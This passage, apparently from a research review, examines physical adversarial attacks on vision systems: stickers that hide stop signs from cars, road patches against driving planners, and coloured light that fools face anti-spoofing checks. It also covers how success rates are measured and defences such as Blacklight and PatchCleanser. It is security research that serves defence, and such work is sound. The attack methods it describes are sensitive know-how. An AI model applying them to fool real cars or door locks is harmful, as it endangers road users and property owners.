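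RP2's 56.8% was also misleading because the detector, YOLO v2, often missed the sign even without stickers. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports the same RP2 rates at every distance, alongside results for a clean sign. YOLO v2 never recognised the clean sign from more than 20 metres away and often missed it from 10 to 20 metres. Averaged over the same six distance ranges, it missed the clean sign 49.6% of the time. The stickers therefore added about seven percentage points, all within ten metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector recognised the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

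### What memory leaves unexplained

On the six unfamiliar models, the average score fell from 39.1% per frame to 12.6% at system level. The 6.67% measured on cars comes from only 30 combinations and is statistically indistinguishable from 12.6%, so memory could account for much of the drop. The results for individual cars fit this explanation less well, because C1 resisted all six designs without such memory, and C2, the only car that any design fooled, had it.

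C1's result is suggestive but not decisive. If each design had a 39.1% chance of working on a car without memory, and the six outcomes were independent, all six would fail about 5% of the time. The success criterion may also have favoured the car, because an attack failed if the stop sign appeared on the display before the car passed it. A single late detection could be enough, even without long-term memory. C1's model may also share fewer weaknesses with the substitutes, which is the usual reason transfer attacks fail. Stored maps cannot explain the result, because no map would show a temporary sign on a car-park roof.

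The low speed probably also made the signs harder to keep hidden. A 45-metre approach takes about 20 seconds at 5 mph and a little over three at 30 mph. With one-second segments and a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each, the formula gives a 12% chance of hiding it throughout the approach at 5 mph and 73% at 30 mph. The tests may therefore understate how often the same signs would stay hidden at normal speeds. The low speed also makes C2's weakness more striking, since two designs kept a stop sign off its display throughout three approaches.

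Multiplying the rates assumes that each segment's outcome is independent of the others. On a real approach, the sticker, the light and the model stay the same, so the outcomes are probably linked. If five segments at 50% were perfectly linked, each pass would either work throughout or fail throughout, and hiding and appearing would both succeed 50% of the time instead of 3.1% and 96.9% respectively. The car tests provide some evidence of such links, as all three passes agreed in every combination. This suggests that fixed properties of the car and the design mattered more than chance.

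Even so, a hiding attack cannot succeed more often overall than it does in its weakest segment. RP2 fooled only 10.0% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, and FTE fooled only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres. If those rates fairly estimate success in a segment, neither attack could do well at system level, however closely the segments were linked. SIB's lowest rate was 56.6%, so linking could raise its score from 45.1% to at most 56.6%.

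A bigger uncertainty is the value of t. The memory tests showed that one second of detection is enough for the cars to store a sign, but did not establish whether a shorter time would also be enough. At 30 mph, a 30-metre approach contains 2.2 segments if t is one second and about 45 if it is 0.05 seconds. A hiding attack that works in 90% of segments would score 79% with the longer t and 1% with the shorter one.

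### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Displaying a sign is a driver-assistance function. A self-driving car must detect a stop sign early enough to stop at the line. Wang, Luo and colleagues studied this in a driving simulator, using hiding attacks on four detectors. They filmed printed signs on a roadside approach from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. The simulator then randomly kept or dropped the car's stop-sign detections at those rates, and the car's tracking, planning and control software determined how it responded.

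The earlier attacks caused no stop-sign violations at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although RP2 had a nominal success rate of 71.2% on its detector. Tracking explains this, because with the settings of Baidu's Apollo driving software, the tracker registers a sign after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, just before the car must brake, SIB made YOLO v3 miss the sign in only 9.6% of frames. If misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign in six given frames is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million.

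The team then redesigned two of the attacks, RP2 and FTE, to work at the distances that matter for braking. They also changed how often the search used each sign size. Earlier attacks sampled sizes evenly, but as a car approaches at constant speed, a sign appears small in the camera image for much longer than it appears large. A sign of width L at distance D has an image width of s = FL/D, where F is the camera's focal length. The time spent near each size is therefore proportional to 1/s², so the search should use a size of 50 pixels four times as often as one of 100.

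Together, the two changes raised the average violation rate from zero to about 70%. At 35 mph, the redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v5 made the car miss the stop in all ten runs. It fooled the detector in 93.4% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, just before the braking distance, compared with 11.8% for the original attack. Sampling sizes realistically gave an average violation rate of about 20% on its own, and concentrating on the critical distances gave about 28%.

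The older attacks' zero violation rate depended partly on the simulated car. In a further test at 35 mph with gentle braking, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with the settings of Autoware, another driving package. The simulation also decided at random whether the car detected the sign in each frame. This may have protected the car, because real misses tend to cluster and a tracker drops a sign only after several misses in a row. For pedestrians, an older attack printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of runs even before the redesign, and in 82% after it.

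The redesigned attacks used full knowledge of the detector. Wang, Xie and colleagues left them out of the later car tests because nobody had shown that the attacks transfer between models. It is still unknown whether they would hide a sign from a production car.

The same detection error can also lead to a safe stop or a dangerous one, depending on the rest of the car. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) altered a stop sign in the CARLA simulator with patterns inspired by published attacks. The car approached at 85 km/h and braked at a constant rate once its confidence score for the sign was high enough. It stopped about four metres before the clean sign, but it detected the altered sign later and stopped about ten metres past it.

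They then replaced the braking rule with one that estimates the distance d to the sign from the height of the detector's box and calculates the deceleration needed to stop in time, a = v²/(2d). At 85 km/h, that is about 7.0 m/s² from 40 metres and 9.3 m/s² from 30 metres, close to the most that a typical car can achieve. With this rule, the car stopped seven metres before the altered sign. Adding a side camera instead of changing the rule also made the car stop before the sign. The test was severe because a car at 85 km/h needs more than twice the braking distance of one at 35 mph. The paper reports a single stopping position for each condition, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of the size of the risk.

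A defence can also delay braking by slowing the software down. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects a detector by running ten randomly varied versions of it and combining their results. On the small computer used in the tests, this cut the processing rate from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4. At 35 mph, a car travels 23 centimetres between frames at the higher rate and 2.9 metres at the lower one. While a tracker waited for four detections at the lower rate, the car would travel almost 12 metres, a large part of the 20 or so it needs to brake. *AdROD* therefore includes a mode that starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. In simulation, this mode was fast enough for the car to stop safely at a stop sign carrying an adversarial patch.

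### When other software overrules the model

Some driving models plan the car's path directly instead of identifying signs. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on three such research systems, NEAT, TCP and Rails, in the CARLA simulator. The researchers placed patches on the road to make the car either stop or steer wrongly. They used each model's parameters but no knowledge of the surrounding software, which they left unchanged in the main tests.

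The stopping patches worked on all three systems. In the detailed tests on TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor an adversarial patch designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting had this effect. Each of three repeats gave the same result. However, the team made the attack easier by switching off realistic lighting on the patches.

The steering patches changed the planned direction in TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both systems compare the model's planned path with the next GPS point on the route, and use the GPS direction if the two differ too much. A separate controller then converts the chosen direction into steering commands. With TCP's GPS rules disabled, the patch made the car leave its lane. Disabling NEAT's GPS rules was not enough, probably because its controller smoothed out the error. The GPS rules alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in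 at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

A rule that checks the car's direction against its route cannot prevent an unnecessary stop, because a stopped car is still in its lane. The same software can therefore block one attack but not another, even when both fool the model. Wong and colleagues tested only two locations and three systems, none in commercial use, so their results do not show how often production cars would override a fooled model's output.

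*Off the Rails (2026)* shows how a planner can count as fooled without driving more dangerously. It tested patches on four planners using NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving scenes. On one driving log, a patch designed to cause collisions had a 100% attack success rate on all four planners, but the collision rate rose only from 16.7% to 33.3% on two of them and from 8.3% to 25.0% on a third. A random pattern also had a 100% success rate on one planner but did not change its collision rate.

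Over a larger set of logs, the targeted patches raised the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% on the planner DiffusionDrive. This is a more useful measure than whether the plan changed. But NAVSIM does not generate new camera images as the car moves, so it cannot be used to test whether a planner would recover as the car approached the patch.

### The checks between a face and a door

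A face recognition system first has to find a face in the image. The face then has to pass presentation-attack detection (also called anti-spoofing or liveness detection), which checks that it is live and undisguised, and the matcher has to accept the identity. Some products also reject poor-quality images. Someone impersonating another person at a door must pass every check, while someone evading a watch list can avoid a match by failing any one of them.

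The position is reversed over a series of frames, because a door that keeps checking may open after one accepted frame, while a watch-list camera may raise an alert after one correct match. ArcFace still recognised people wearing the forehead patch designed by Kaznacheev and colleagues in more than a quarter of video frames, which could be enough for an alert.

Most physical studies test only the matcher. According to Wang, Zhou and colleagues, researchers usually photograph someone wearing the adversarial object and submit the picture to an open-source model or a commercial service. The picture does not pass through the camera and liveness check of a finished product.

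*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also covers the system's other checks. In its attack, AdvColor, the attacker holds a printed photograph of the target person in front of the camera and lights it with a coloured lamp. The photograph already resembles the target, so the main task is to find a colour that makes the anti-spoofing model accept it as a live face.

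The search covers three numbers, the strengths of red, green and blue, and needs only yes-or-no answers from the anti-spoofing model. It also uses a quality score to keep the light from spoiling the picture. In each round, the program tries 30 colours under 40 simulated changes of angle, brightness and position, which takes 1,200 queries. A search took 24,315 queries on average, or about 20 rounds. Without the simulated changes, an attack on the anti-spoofing model alone took 34 queries.

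In the physical test, Cao and colleagues photographed the lit prints with a phone and passed the pictures to their own three-stage system. Under ordinary light, 7% of the prints fooled the anti-spoofing model, compared with 96% under the coloured light in the best arrangement of lamp and camera. The abstract gives a success rate of 88% against the whole system, but the paper defines that rate as the share of correct matches among pictures that passed the anti-spoofing and quality checks. The share that passed all three checks was therefore at most 0.96 × 0.88, or 84%. It would be lower if some pictures failed the quality check, but the paper does not report how many did.

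With one fixed purple light for every photograph, 95% of prints passed the anti-spoofing model when the camera faced them, but only 60% did when the camera was 30° to the side. The same change in angle reduced the matching rate from 87% to 42%. A purple lamp would also attract a guard's attention, though many doors have no guard. Half of the 40 industry workers in an online survey said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks.

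Two commercial anti-spoofing models were much harder to fool, accepting 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photographs taken under randomly chosen colours. Cao and colleagues could not search for the best colour because the services limited access, so these figures do not measure how well a full attack would work. There is also no figure for the same prints under ordinary light. As further protection, the services required the picture to include the area around the face, which could reveal the edge of the paper, and one service often rejected faces in coloured light before checking whether they were live.

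Independent laboratories certify liveness checks, commonly using the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. The standard specifies how to test presentation-attack detection and report its errors, including the share of attacks of each type that it wrongly accepts. Laboratories typically test with printed photographs, videos on a screen and masks. A certificate covers the tested version of the product and the kinds of object used in testing. Unless these included adversarial patterns, the certificate gives little indication of how the product would handle a live person wearing printed spectacle frames, or a photograph under a light chosen to fool that particular model. It also does not cover image files fed into the software in place of the camera's picture, because the standard deals with attacks presented to the camera.

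## When two attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is the number of successful trials divided by the number of trials counted. Studies of physical attacks have counted video frames, photographs, pairs of faces, drives past a sign and finished designs as trials, and each choice can give a different rate for the same attack. Comparing two rates requires the same kind of trial, matching experimental conditions and enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance.

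### What the fraction counts

An attack success rate depends heavily on the unit it is measured in. At night, stop-sign posters made by DiffSign, an attack that creates false road signs with an image generator, fooled a detector in 47.8% of video frames. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* argues that the same posters could reach 100% on a production car because of the car's memory for signs. The paper calls both figures attack success rates, but the 47.8% was measured over frames, while the 100% is inferred for whole drives.

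Researchers also count different outcomes as successes. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of simulated patches on photographs of real road signs, counts an attack as a success if the detector misses the sign or gives it the wrong class. The Harman team, which wanted a car to read a false speed limit, counted a missed sign as a failure.

The third choice is which cases to leave out. In a simplified version of REAP with 11 sign types, the detector Faster R-CNN failed to recognise 20.2% of signs without a patch and 50.5% with a small patch. A study could report the attack's success as 50.5% (all failures), 30.3 percentage points (the increase in failures) or 38.0% (that increase as a share of the 79.8% of signs recognised without the patch). Hingun and colleagues report 39.2%, because they count only the signs that the detector recognised without the patch and measure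 the share of those it missed with the patch.

In *RobFR*, a face recognition benchmark, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) instead count every pair of photographs, including those the model already judged wrongly. This hardly matters for a model with 99.5% accuracy. But one model they had hardened against attack was only 85.0% accurate, so about 15% of its pairs would count as successes without any attack.

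### Six conditions to hold constant

Even when two success rates measure the same fraction, they can rank two classes of attack only if the target, goal, pattern area, attacker knowledge, grade of physical evidence and budget are also the same. In each row of the table, mainly one of these conditions changes.

| Condition | What changed | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | DiffSign's digital pictures, on the detectors DETR and Mask R-CNN | 42.0% | 100% |
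| Goal | SIB on six unfamiliar detectors, hiding and appearing | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Pattern area | REAP, patches of 100 and 400 square inches | 39.2% | 82.0% |
| Attacker knowledge | Fernandez and colleagues, attack on OmniDrive with a patch made on another model and on OmniDrive itself | 58.3% | 84.4% |
| Physical evidence | REAP's small patch, in realistic and simple simulation | 39.2% | 73.1% |
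| Budget | Feng and colleagues' stickers, with 572 and 62,100 queries | 19.9% | 76.4% |

The differences range from 26 to 58 percentage points, so a mismatch in a single condition can easily exceed a real difference between two methods. The row for physical evidence compares two kinds of simulation, and the difference between simulation and a printed object can be even larger.

The success rate also depends on how many objects one design has to work on. On a Faster R-CNN that Hingun and colleagues had hardened against patches, a patch made for a whole class of signs succeeded on 5.1% of signs. The rate rose to 16.0% when they made a separate patch for each sign.

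### Why 97% and 6.67% are not a verdict

DiffSign succeeded in 97% of drives past its posters, while the attacks in the four-car study succeeded in 6.67% of combinations. Both experiments relied on transfer and judged success by the car's display, but the gap may not be due to DiffSign's generative method. DiffSign's posters had to make a sign appear, whereas the stickers in the four-car study had to hide one. The two teams also used different sets of cars and mostly different signs.

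The difference in goal alone could account for much of the 90-point gap between the two headline figures. Wang, Xie and colleagues calculated system-level scores for SIB, an attack that uses no generator, and found that appearing beat hiding by 52 points on unfamiliar detectors. Their calculation concerns academic detectors with a simulated memory, so the remaining 38 points can't be attributed to the generator.

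A fair test would drive the same cars past SIB's and DiffSign's appearing posters, printed at the same size. The DiffSign paper comes closer to this in a driving simulator, with ten drives for each attack. The car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign every time and never for SIB's, which the car's detector recognised only at close range. This comparison holds the goal and the grade of evidence constant. However, the car also never stopped for NDD's posters, which, like DiffSign's, come from an image generator. The result favours DiffSign over two older attacks but doesn't show that generated patterns work better than pixel patterns in general.

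### Three successes in three runs

Wang, Xie and colleagues write that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination of car and design, because all three of its runs had the same result. That is true of tests that divide by the standard deviation, but an exact binomial interval can be calculated even when every run has the same result.

If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of three successes in three runs is p³. A 95% interval excludes rates that would make this result less than 2.5% likely, so its lower limit solves p³ = 0.025. This gives p = 0.29 and an interval from 29% to 100%. For three failures, the interval is 0% to 71%.

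Even three successes for one design and three failures for another are weak evidence that the first is better. If the two were equally good and three of the six runs succeeded, one design would get all three successes 10% of the time by chance, since this happens in two of the 20 ways to distribute three successes over six runs. If every run of a design succeeds, it takes six runs to exclude a true success rate below 50%, and 36 to exclude one below 90%.

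Wang, Xie and colleagues had practical reasons to stop at three runs per sign. Testing 14 signs took over two hours for each car, and 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed. They also argue that more runs would probably have given the same results, because a car has many chances to detect the sign during each approach. They may well be right about that car on that afternoon, but more runs would not show how the same sticker performs on another car.

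The interval of about 1% to 22% for the overall rate, two successes in 30, assumes that the results are independent. But they come from five pairings of a car with a sign, each tested with six designs, and both successes belong to one pairing. A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. A standard estimate of ρ from these data is 0.2, so the 30 combinations carry about as much information as 30 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 15 independent ones. The same rate, one success in 15, gives an interval of 0.2% to 32%. The estimate of ρ is very rough because there are only two successes. If all six designs in each pairing always succeeded or failed together, there would be only five independent results.

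DiffSign's 97% success rate has a similar weakness. The paper gives no raw counts, but 29 successes in 30 drives would fit, with a confidence interval of 83% to 99.9%. Because the drives involved only two cars, that interval would apply to how reliably the posters fool those two and couldn't be used to estimate how many other models they would fool.

### What a blank patch or a pasted face would do

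Any patch covers part of a face or sign, which can cause an error whatever the pattern. A study of hiding or dodging therefore needs a plain patch of the same size and shape in the same place. Let b be the success rate of the plain patch and a that of the attack. If the attack also works wherever the plain patch does, the pattern is responsible for success in

(a − b) / (1 − b)

of the cases in which covering alone would have failed. The correction can change a ranking. GaP, the forehead patch, had a higher raw success rate on FaceNet than on ArcFace, but with the strip of another person's forehead as the baseline, the corrected rates are 57% for FaceNet and 80% for ArcFace.

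Impersonation needs a different control, because a blank patch rarely makes someone resemble a chosen person, while a piece of that person's face often does. Xiao and colleagues pasted the target's eye region onto the attacker's photograph. Without any search, this fooled CosFace in 37.0% of cases, FaceNet in 30.0% and the commercial service Aliyun in 9.0%. On these models and on Face++, the pixel search that started from the attacker's own face did no better than pasting. GenAP beat pasting by 8 to 21 points, and that margin is a better measure of what its search achieved than its raw success rate.

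REAP's main results compare patched signs with unpatched ones, so the 39.2% for a small patch includes any effect that a blank square of the same size would have had.

### Benchmarks with common conditions

A benchmark removes several of these problems by running many attacks on the same targets and images. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks on classifiers of ordinary photographs. The strongest query attacks, CISA (which receives only labels) and MCG (which receives scores), also used substitute models. They are therefore hybrids, and their success is not evidence that queries alone are effective.

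Among transfer attacks for which any wrong answer counts as success, the best single method was SIA, which applies several transformations to each picture during the search. Zheng and colleagues also tried 98 pairs of transfer attacks, and the best pair, SIA with an ensemble of substitute models, succeeded in 78.5% of cases. The ranking of the methods stayed consistent when they repeated their tests on five random sets of 1,000 photographs, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to luck in choosing the photographs.

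BlackboxBench does not show whether query or transfer attacks are better. For query attacks, it reports the success rate and the number of queries on each target, while for transfer attacks it averages the success rate over many targets. It also tests the two types of attack on different ImageNet photographs and different sets of target models. All the attacks make small digital changes across the whole image, so the benchmark provides no evidence about patches or printing.

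REAP aims to make simulated patches on road signs realistic. It contains 14,651 signs in street photographs from around the world. For each sign, software works out the viewing angle, the contrast α and the brightness β, then tilts the patch to match and changes each pixel value P to αP + β. Hingun and colleagues chose this method by comparing simulated patches with real ones, using 44 pairs of photographs of signs with and without a printed patch.

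They then ran white-box attacks on three detectors. On Faster R-CNN, the small patch succeeded on 39.2% of the realistic signs, compared with 73.1% in a simpler test that placed a drawn sign on background photographs. Lighting was a major reason for the gap, since removing the lighting step raised success by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and by 23 on YOLOF, another detector. The sign types that were easiest to attack in the simple test were often not the easiest in the realistic one, so the simple test did not exaggerate every rate equally and may not rank attacks correctly.

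In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) also found lower success than the original papers had reported. They collected 23 published physical attacks and 48 detectors, and tested most of the patterns on vehicles and people in the CARLA driving simulator. They tested each attack under the same 7,200 combinations of object, weather, camera position and place, with unaltered objects and random patterns as controls. They measured success as the relative fall in recall, the share of objects that the detector finds. Some vehicle attacks, such as the camouflage pattern ACTIVE, reduced recall by more than 70%, while other vehicle attacks and most attacks on person detection reduced it by less than 20%.

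Lian and colleagues attribute the shortfall to newer detectors and more demanding conditions. Both differ from those in the original papers, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The benchmark also tests finished patterns, so its ranking still reflects any advantage a designer gained from a better substitute model.

RobFR tests 15 ordinary face recognition models, nine hardened ones and two commercial services with white-box and transfer attacks. Yang and colleagues found that a model's architecture affected its robustness more than its training objective did, and that small networks for phones were the easiest to fool. Highly accurate models were not consistently more robust.

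Even within one benchmark, whether dodging or impersonation is easier depends on the match threshold. In the strongest white-box attack that Yang and colleagues tested, impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 ordinary models, contrary to the usual view that dodging is easier. On MobileNet, for example, the typical change was 0.44 levels out of 255 for impersonation and 0.62 for dodging. Yang and colleagues still conclude that impersonation is harder overall. They set each model's threshold for the best accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. A face-recognition lock would use a stricter threshold, which would make dodging easier and impersonation harder.

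More recent work has moved towards testing whole driving systems. *MetAdv* (2025) combines 23 digital and 10 physical attacks in one platform built on CARLA, where the car's reactions affect what its camera sees next. Researchers can connect driving software, hardware or a complete vehicle to it. Wong and colleagues also tested complete systems under the same simulated conditions, but only with patches designed using the target models.

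The table shows where BlackboxBench, REAP, PADetBench and RobFR provide evidence for comparing query, transfer and generative attacks. A dash means none of the four provides any.

| What the attacker changes | Query | Transfer | Generator against pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs of ordinary objects | BlackboxBench | BlackboxBench | – |
| Whole photographs of faces | – | RobFR | – |
| A patch on a face | – | – | – |
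| A patch on a road sign | – | REAP, in a small test on hardened detectors | – |
| Patterns on vehicles and clothing | – | PADetBench, for detectors that the designers had not used | – |

The last column is empty because none of the four compares generated patterns with pixel patterns under equal information and budgets. PADetBench includes naturalistic patches for clothing, but it groups attacks by the object they target. The row for face patches is also empty, so readers have to rely on individual studies, such as the GenAP experiments, for spectacle frames and forehead patches. The row for road signs would be the easiest to complete. REAP already supplies the signs and the lighting, so researchers would only have to fix the patch area, cap the number of queries and run all three kinds of attack on the same detectors.

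## Which defences each class is likely to evade

Each defence relies on a signal that attacks produce. Stateful detection relies on a run of near-duplicate queries, certified masking on a change confined to a small area, purification on a pattern that looks unnatural, and cross-checks on a conflict with other evidence about the scene. A class of attack evades the defences whose signals it doesn't produce. Experiments have measured whether some attacks evade particular defences. Other conclusions are inferred from how the attack and the defence work, so they are less certain.

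### Detecting a search in progress

A query attacker usually submits many similar images, because each step of the search changes the previous image only a little. Stateful detection stores past queries and looks for such runs. Early versions banned the offending account, which did little against an attacker with many accounts. In one example from Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, such an attacker still got answers to 322 of 328 queries. Their own detector, Blacklight, ignores accounts and compares each image with all stored ones. It first reduces the image to a short fingerprint:

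1. It adds a secret random value to each pixel value, wraps the result round at 255 and sorts it into bands 50 levels wide. Most small changes to the image disappear at this step.
2. It lays the banded values out in one long row and cuts the row into overlapping segments, usually of 20 values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 segments.
3. It puts each segment through a one-way hash function. Identical segments always give the same number, but nobody can work back from the number to the segment.
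4. It keeps the top 50 numbers as the fingerprint.

Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored fingerprint. Unrelated photographs share almost none, but changing a single value in an image affects at most 20 of its 3,053 segments, so it usually leaves the fingerprint unchanged.

Li and colleagues ran eight query attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits, German road signs and everyday objects, and the Blacklight defence detected every attack. Without Blacklight, HopSkipJump succeeded against the road-sign classifier in 95% of cases and needed 10,392 queries on average. Blacklight detected it after about five queries. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, none of the eight attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. These attacks all make small digital changes across the whole image. The test closest to a physical attack used Sparse-RS,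 which searches for an adversarial patch. Blacklight detected all of those attacks too and flagged over 97.6% of their queries, but Li and colleagues say query-based patch attacks need more testing.

The rate of false alarms depends on how similar the harmless images are to one another. Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet photographs, but 1.74% of some 554,000 frames from videos of celebrities' faces. A door camera films the same people in the same place every day, so Blacklight's false alarm rate there would probably be higher still.

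Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show why better tuning can't remove this problem. In their simplest model, the detector rounds every number in an image and flags the query if the result matches an earlier one. Let a be the false-alarm rate, and r the probability that the attacker's random change leaves every rounded number as it was. The detection rate is then at most

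a + (1 − a) · r.

With r at 60% and a at 1%, the detector can catch at most 60.4% of attack queries. Coarser rounding would raise r, but it would also make more harmless images match, which raises a. (The paper's printed formula uses the probability that every number changes, although its proof needs the probability that at least one does. The formula above follows the proof.)

Hooda and colleagues measured the same trade-off on Blacklight and another detector, PIHA. Catching more attack queries always meant flagging more harmless ones. Their more general limit on detection gets stricter as harmless queries become more alike, which suggests stateful detection suits an upload service better than a camera feed, where successive frames look alike.

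*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second test to reduce false alarms. In a query attack, each image depends on earlier answers, so the model's scores are related over time, whereas the scores of harmless video frames should not be. On streams that mixed harmless and hostile queries, the paper's detector had a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector. Both rates are far above Blacklight's 1.74% on face videos, so a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without a description of the images used to measure it. Lee and colleagues also report that attackers who adapt to stateful detectors, including Blacklight, have weakened them.

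Blacklight needs little memory or processing time. A million fingerprints fit in 2 GB, and checking a small image takes 4 to 8 milliseconds on a desktop processor, compared with 50 for the classifier. Because storage is finite, the operator has to clear old fingerprints, perhaps every day or two.

### Limiting what each answer is worth

A rate limit slows any long search, even if the system doesn't recognise it as an attack, and a lockout after a few failures ends the search almost at once. But a rate limit hardly affects the attack by Kim and colleagues, which uses a fixed batch of queries. At 20 queries a minute, the 100 comparisons for each target would take five minutes, and the 4,950 comparisons needed once beforehand would take about four hours. This is a strong inference from the query counts.

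Operators can also round, alter or withhold a model's scores. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, 2022) altered a classifier's scores to mislead attacks that rely on them. Under a score-based attack with 2,500 queries, the classifier kept 80.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defence. Altering the scores should not affect an attack that uses only labels.

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add random noise to each query. They find that the protection depends on how large this noise is compared with the attacker's own trial changes. An attacker designing a bold patch can make large trial changes, so noise mild enough to preserve accuracy would probably protect less against patches than against faint digital attacks.

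### Why transfer attacks and fixed batches leave little trace

These defences can do little against a transfer attack, because the attacker presents only the finished object to the target. Li and colleagues place such attacks outside Blacklight's scope and suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training. The operator of the final target also cannot see a query search run on a local stand-in, like the one that produced the GaP forehead patch.

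A fixed batch sends queries to the target system, but Kim and colleagues choose their 100 faces in advance, and the faces differ from one another. This design suggests that Blacklight would find few near-duplicates among them and that the test of Lee and colleagues would find no dependence on earlier answers. An operator who stored fingerprints of both pictures in each comparison might still notice repetition, because the attacker compares the same photograph of the target person 100 times and reuses the same 100 faces for the next target person.

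### Limiting how much a patch can do

Another group of defences limits how much of the image the design can affect, regardless of how the attacker found it. PatchGuard, published in 2021, uses a network in which each internal measurement, or feature, depends on only a small region of the image, so a small patch can alter only a few features. To change the label, the patch has to push those features to abnormally large values, which the defence can detect and mask out.

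Feng and colleagues tested GRAPHITE, their label-only query attack, on a classifier protected by PatchGuard. For each of 50 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, they tried to make the classifier give the first image the second's label. The perturbations worked under 72.5% of simulated transformations on average and took 153,400 queries each. They changed an average of 16.5% of the pixels, though 17 of the 50 changed less than 10%. The changed pixels didn't have to form a single patch, so they could influence many features at once.

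Feng and colleagues ran their test digitally and kept the transformations fairly mild. They limited rotation to 10 degrees and left out lighting changes so that the protected classifier would still recognise untouched pictures under more than half of the transformations. PatchGuard's guarantee covers one patch in one place. They measured what happens when an attacker ignores that restriction, as anyone with several stickers can, so their result doesn't contradict the guarantee.

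### How certified masking works

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) offers a guarantee that works with any image classifier. The defender chooses the largest patch to defend against, and the software prepares a set of square masks arranged so that at least one completely covers a patch of that size, wherever it lies. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For example, a patch 5 pixels wide and a spacing of 5 pixels require masks at least 9 pixels wide.

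The classifier then labels the picture once with each mask in place. If all the labels agree, the defence outputs that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask in turn. If the label never changes, the defence outputs it, and otherwise it discards that label. If it discards every minority label, it outputs the majority label.

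To find out which pictures the guarantee covers, the defender takes clean pictures with known labels and checks that the classifier is right under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations, counting each mask on its own. Suppose a picture passes, and an attacker then adds a patch to it:

- At least one mask covers the patch. The classifier then sees the clean picture with a mask on it, and answers correctly. The first answers therefore can't all agree on a wrong label.
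- A wrong minority label can't survive the second round. One of the second masks covers the patch, which leaves the clean picture with two masks on it. The classifier's correct answer breaks the agreement.
- A wrong majority label can't win by default. The correct answer is then in the minority, and its mask already covers the patch. Every second mask leaves the clean picture with two masks on it, so the correct answer survives and the defence outputs it.

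The argument does not depend on what is on the patch, so the guarantee applies equally to patches made by query, transfer or generative methods. It holds even if the attacker knows the classifier's parameters and the positions of all the masks.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass the check. With a vision transformer on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues measured these rates for one square patch:

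| Share of the picture covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% | 46.1% |
| 25% | 20.5% |

The defence reduced accuracy on clean pictures only slightly, from 84.8% to 83.9% with masks for a 2% patch. But it took about 0.67 seconds per picture with 36 masks, and a car at 35 mph travels over ten metres in that time. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of pictures.

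### Road signs with the number hidden

Masks cause a special problem on road signs because a small symbol often determines the meaning. With the digits covered, for example, a 30 looks like an 80. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to two ordinary classifiers of German signs and could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of pictures. On the smaller classifier, a mask over the centre of the sign raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs passed the certification check.

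Retraining both classifiers on pictures masked in two places, mostly near the centre, raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. The guarantee applies to a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, which is a square about 9 cm across on a 60 cm wide sign that fills the frame.

The retrained classifiers must rely on whatever the masks leave visible. Speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, so it is unclear how well the remaining clues would work on other roads or with other cameras. Saxena and colleagues trained each version once and used only digital patches.

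### What lies outside the guarantee

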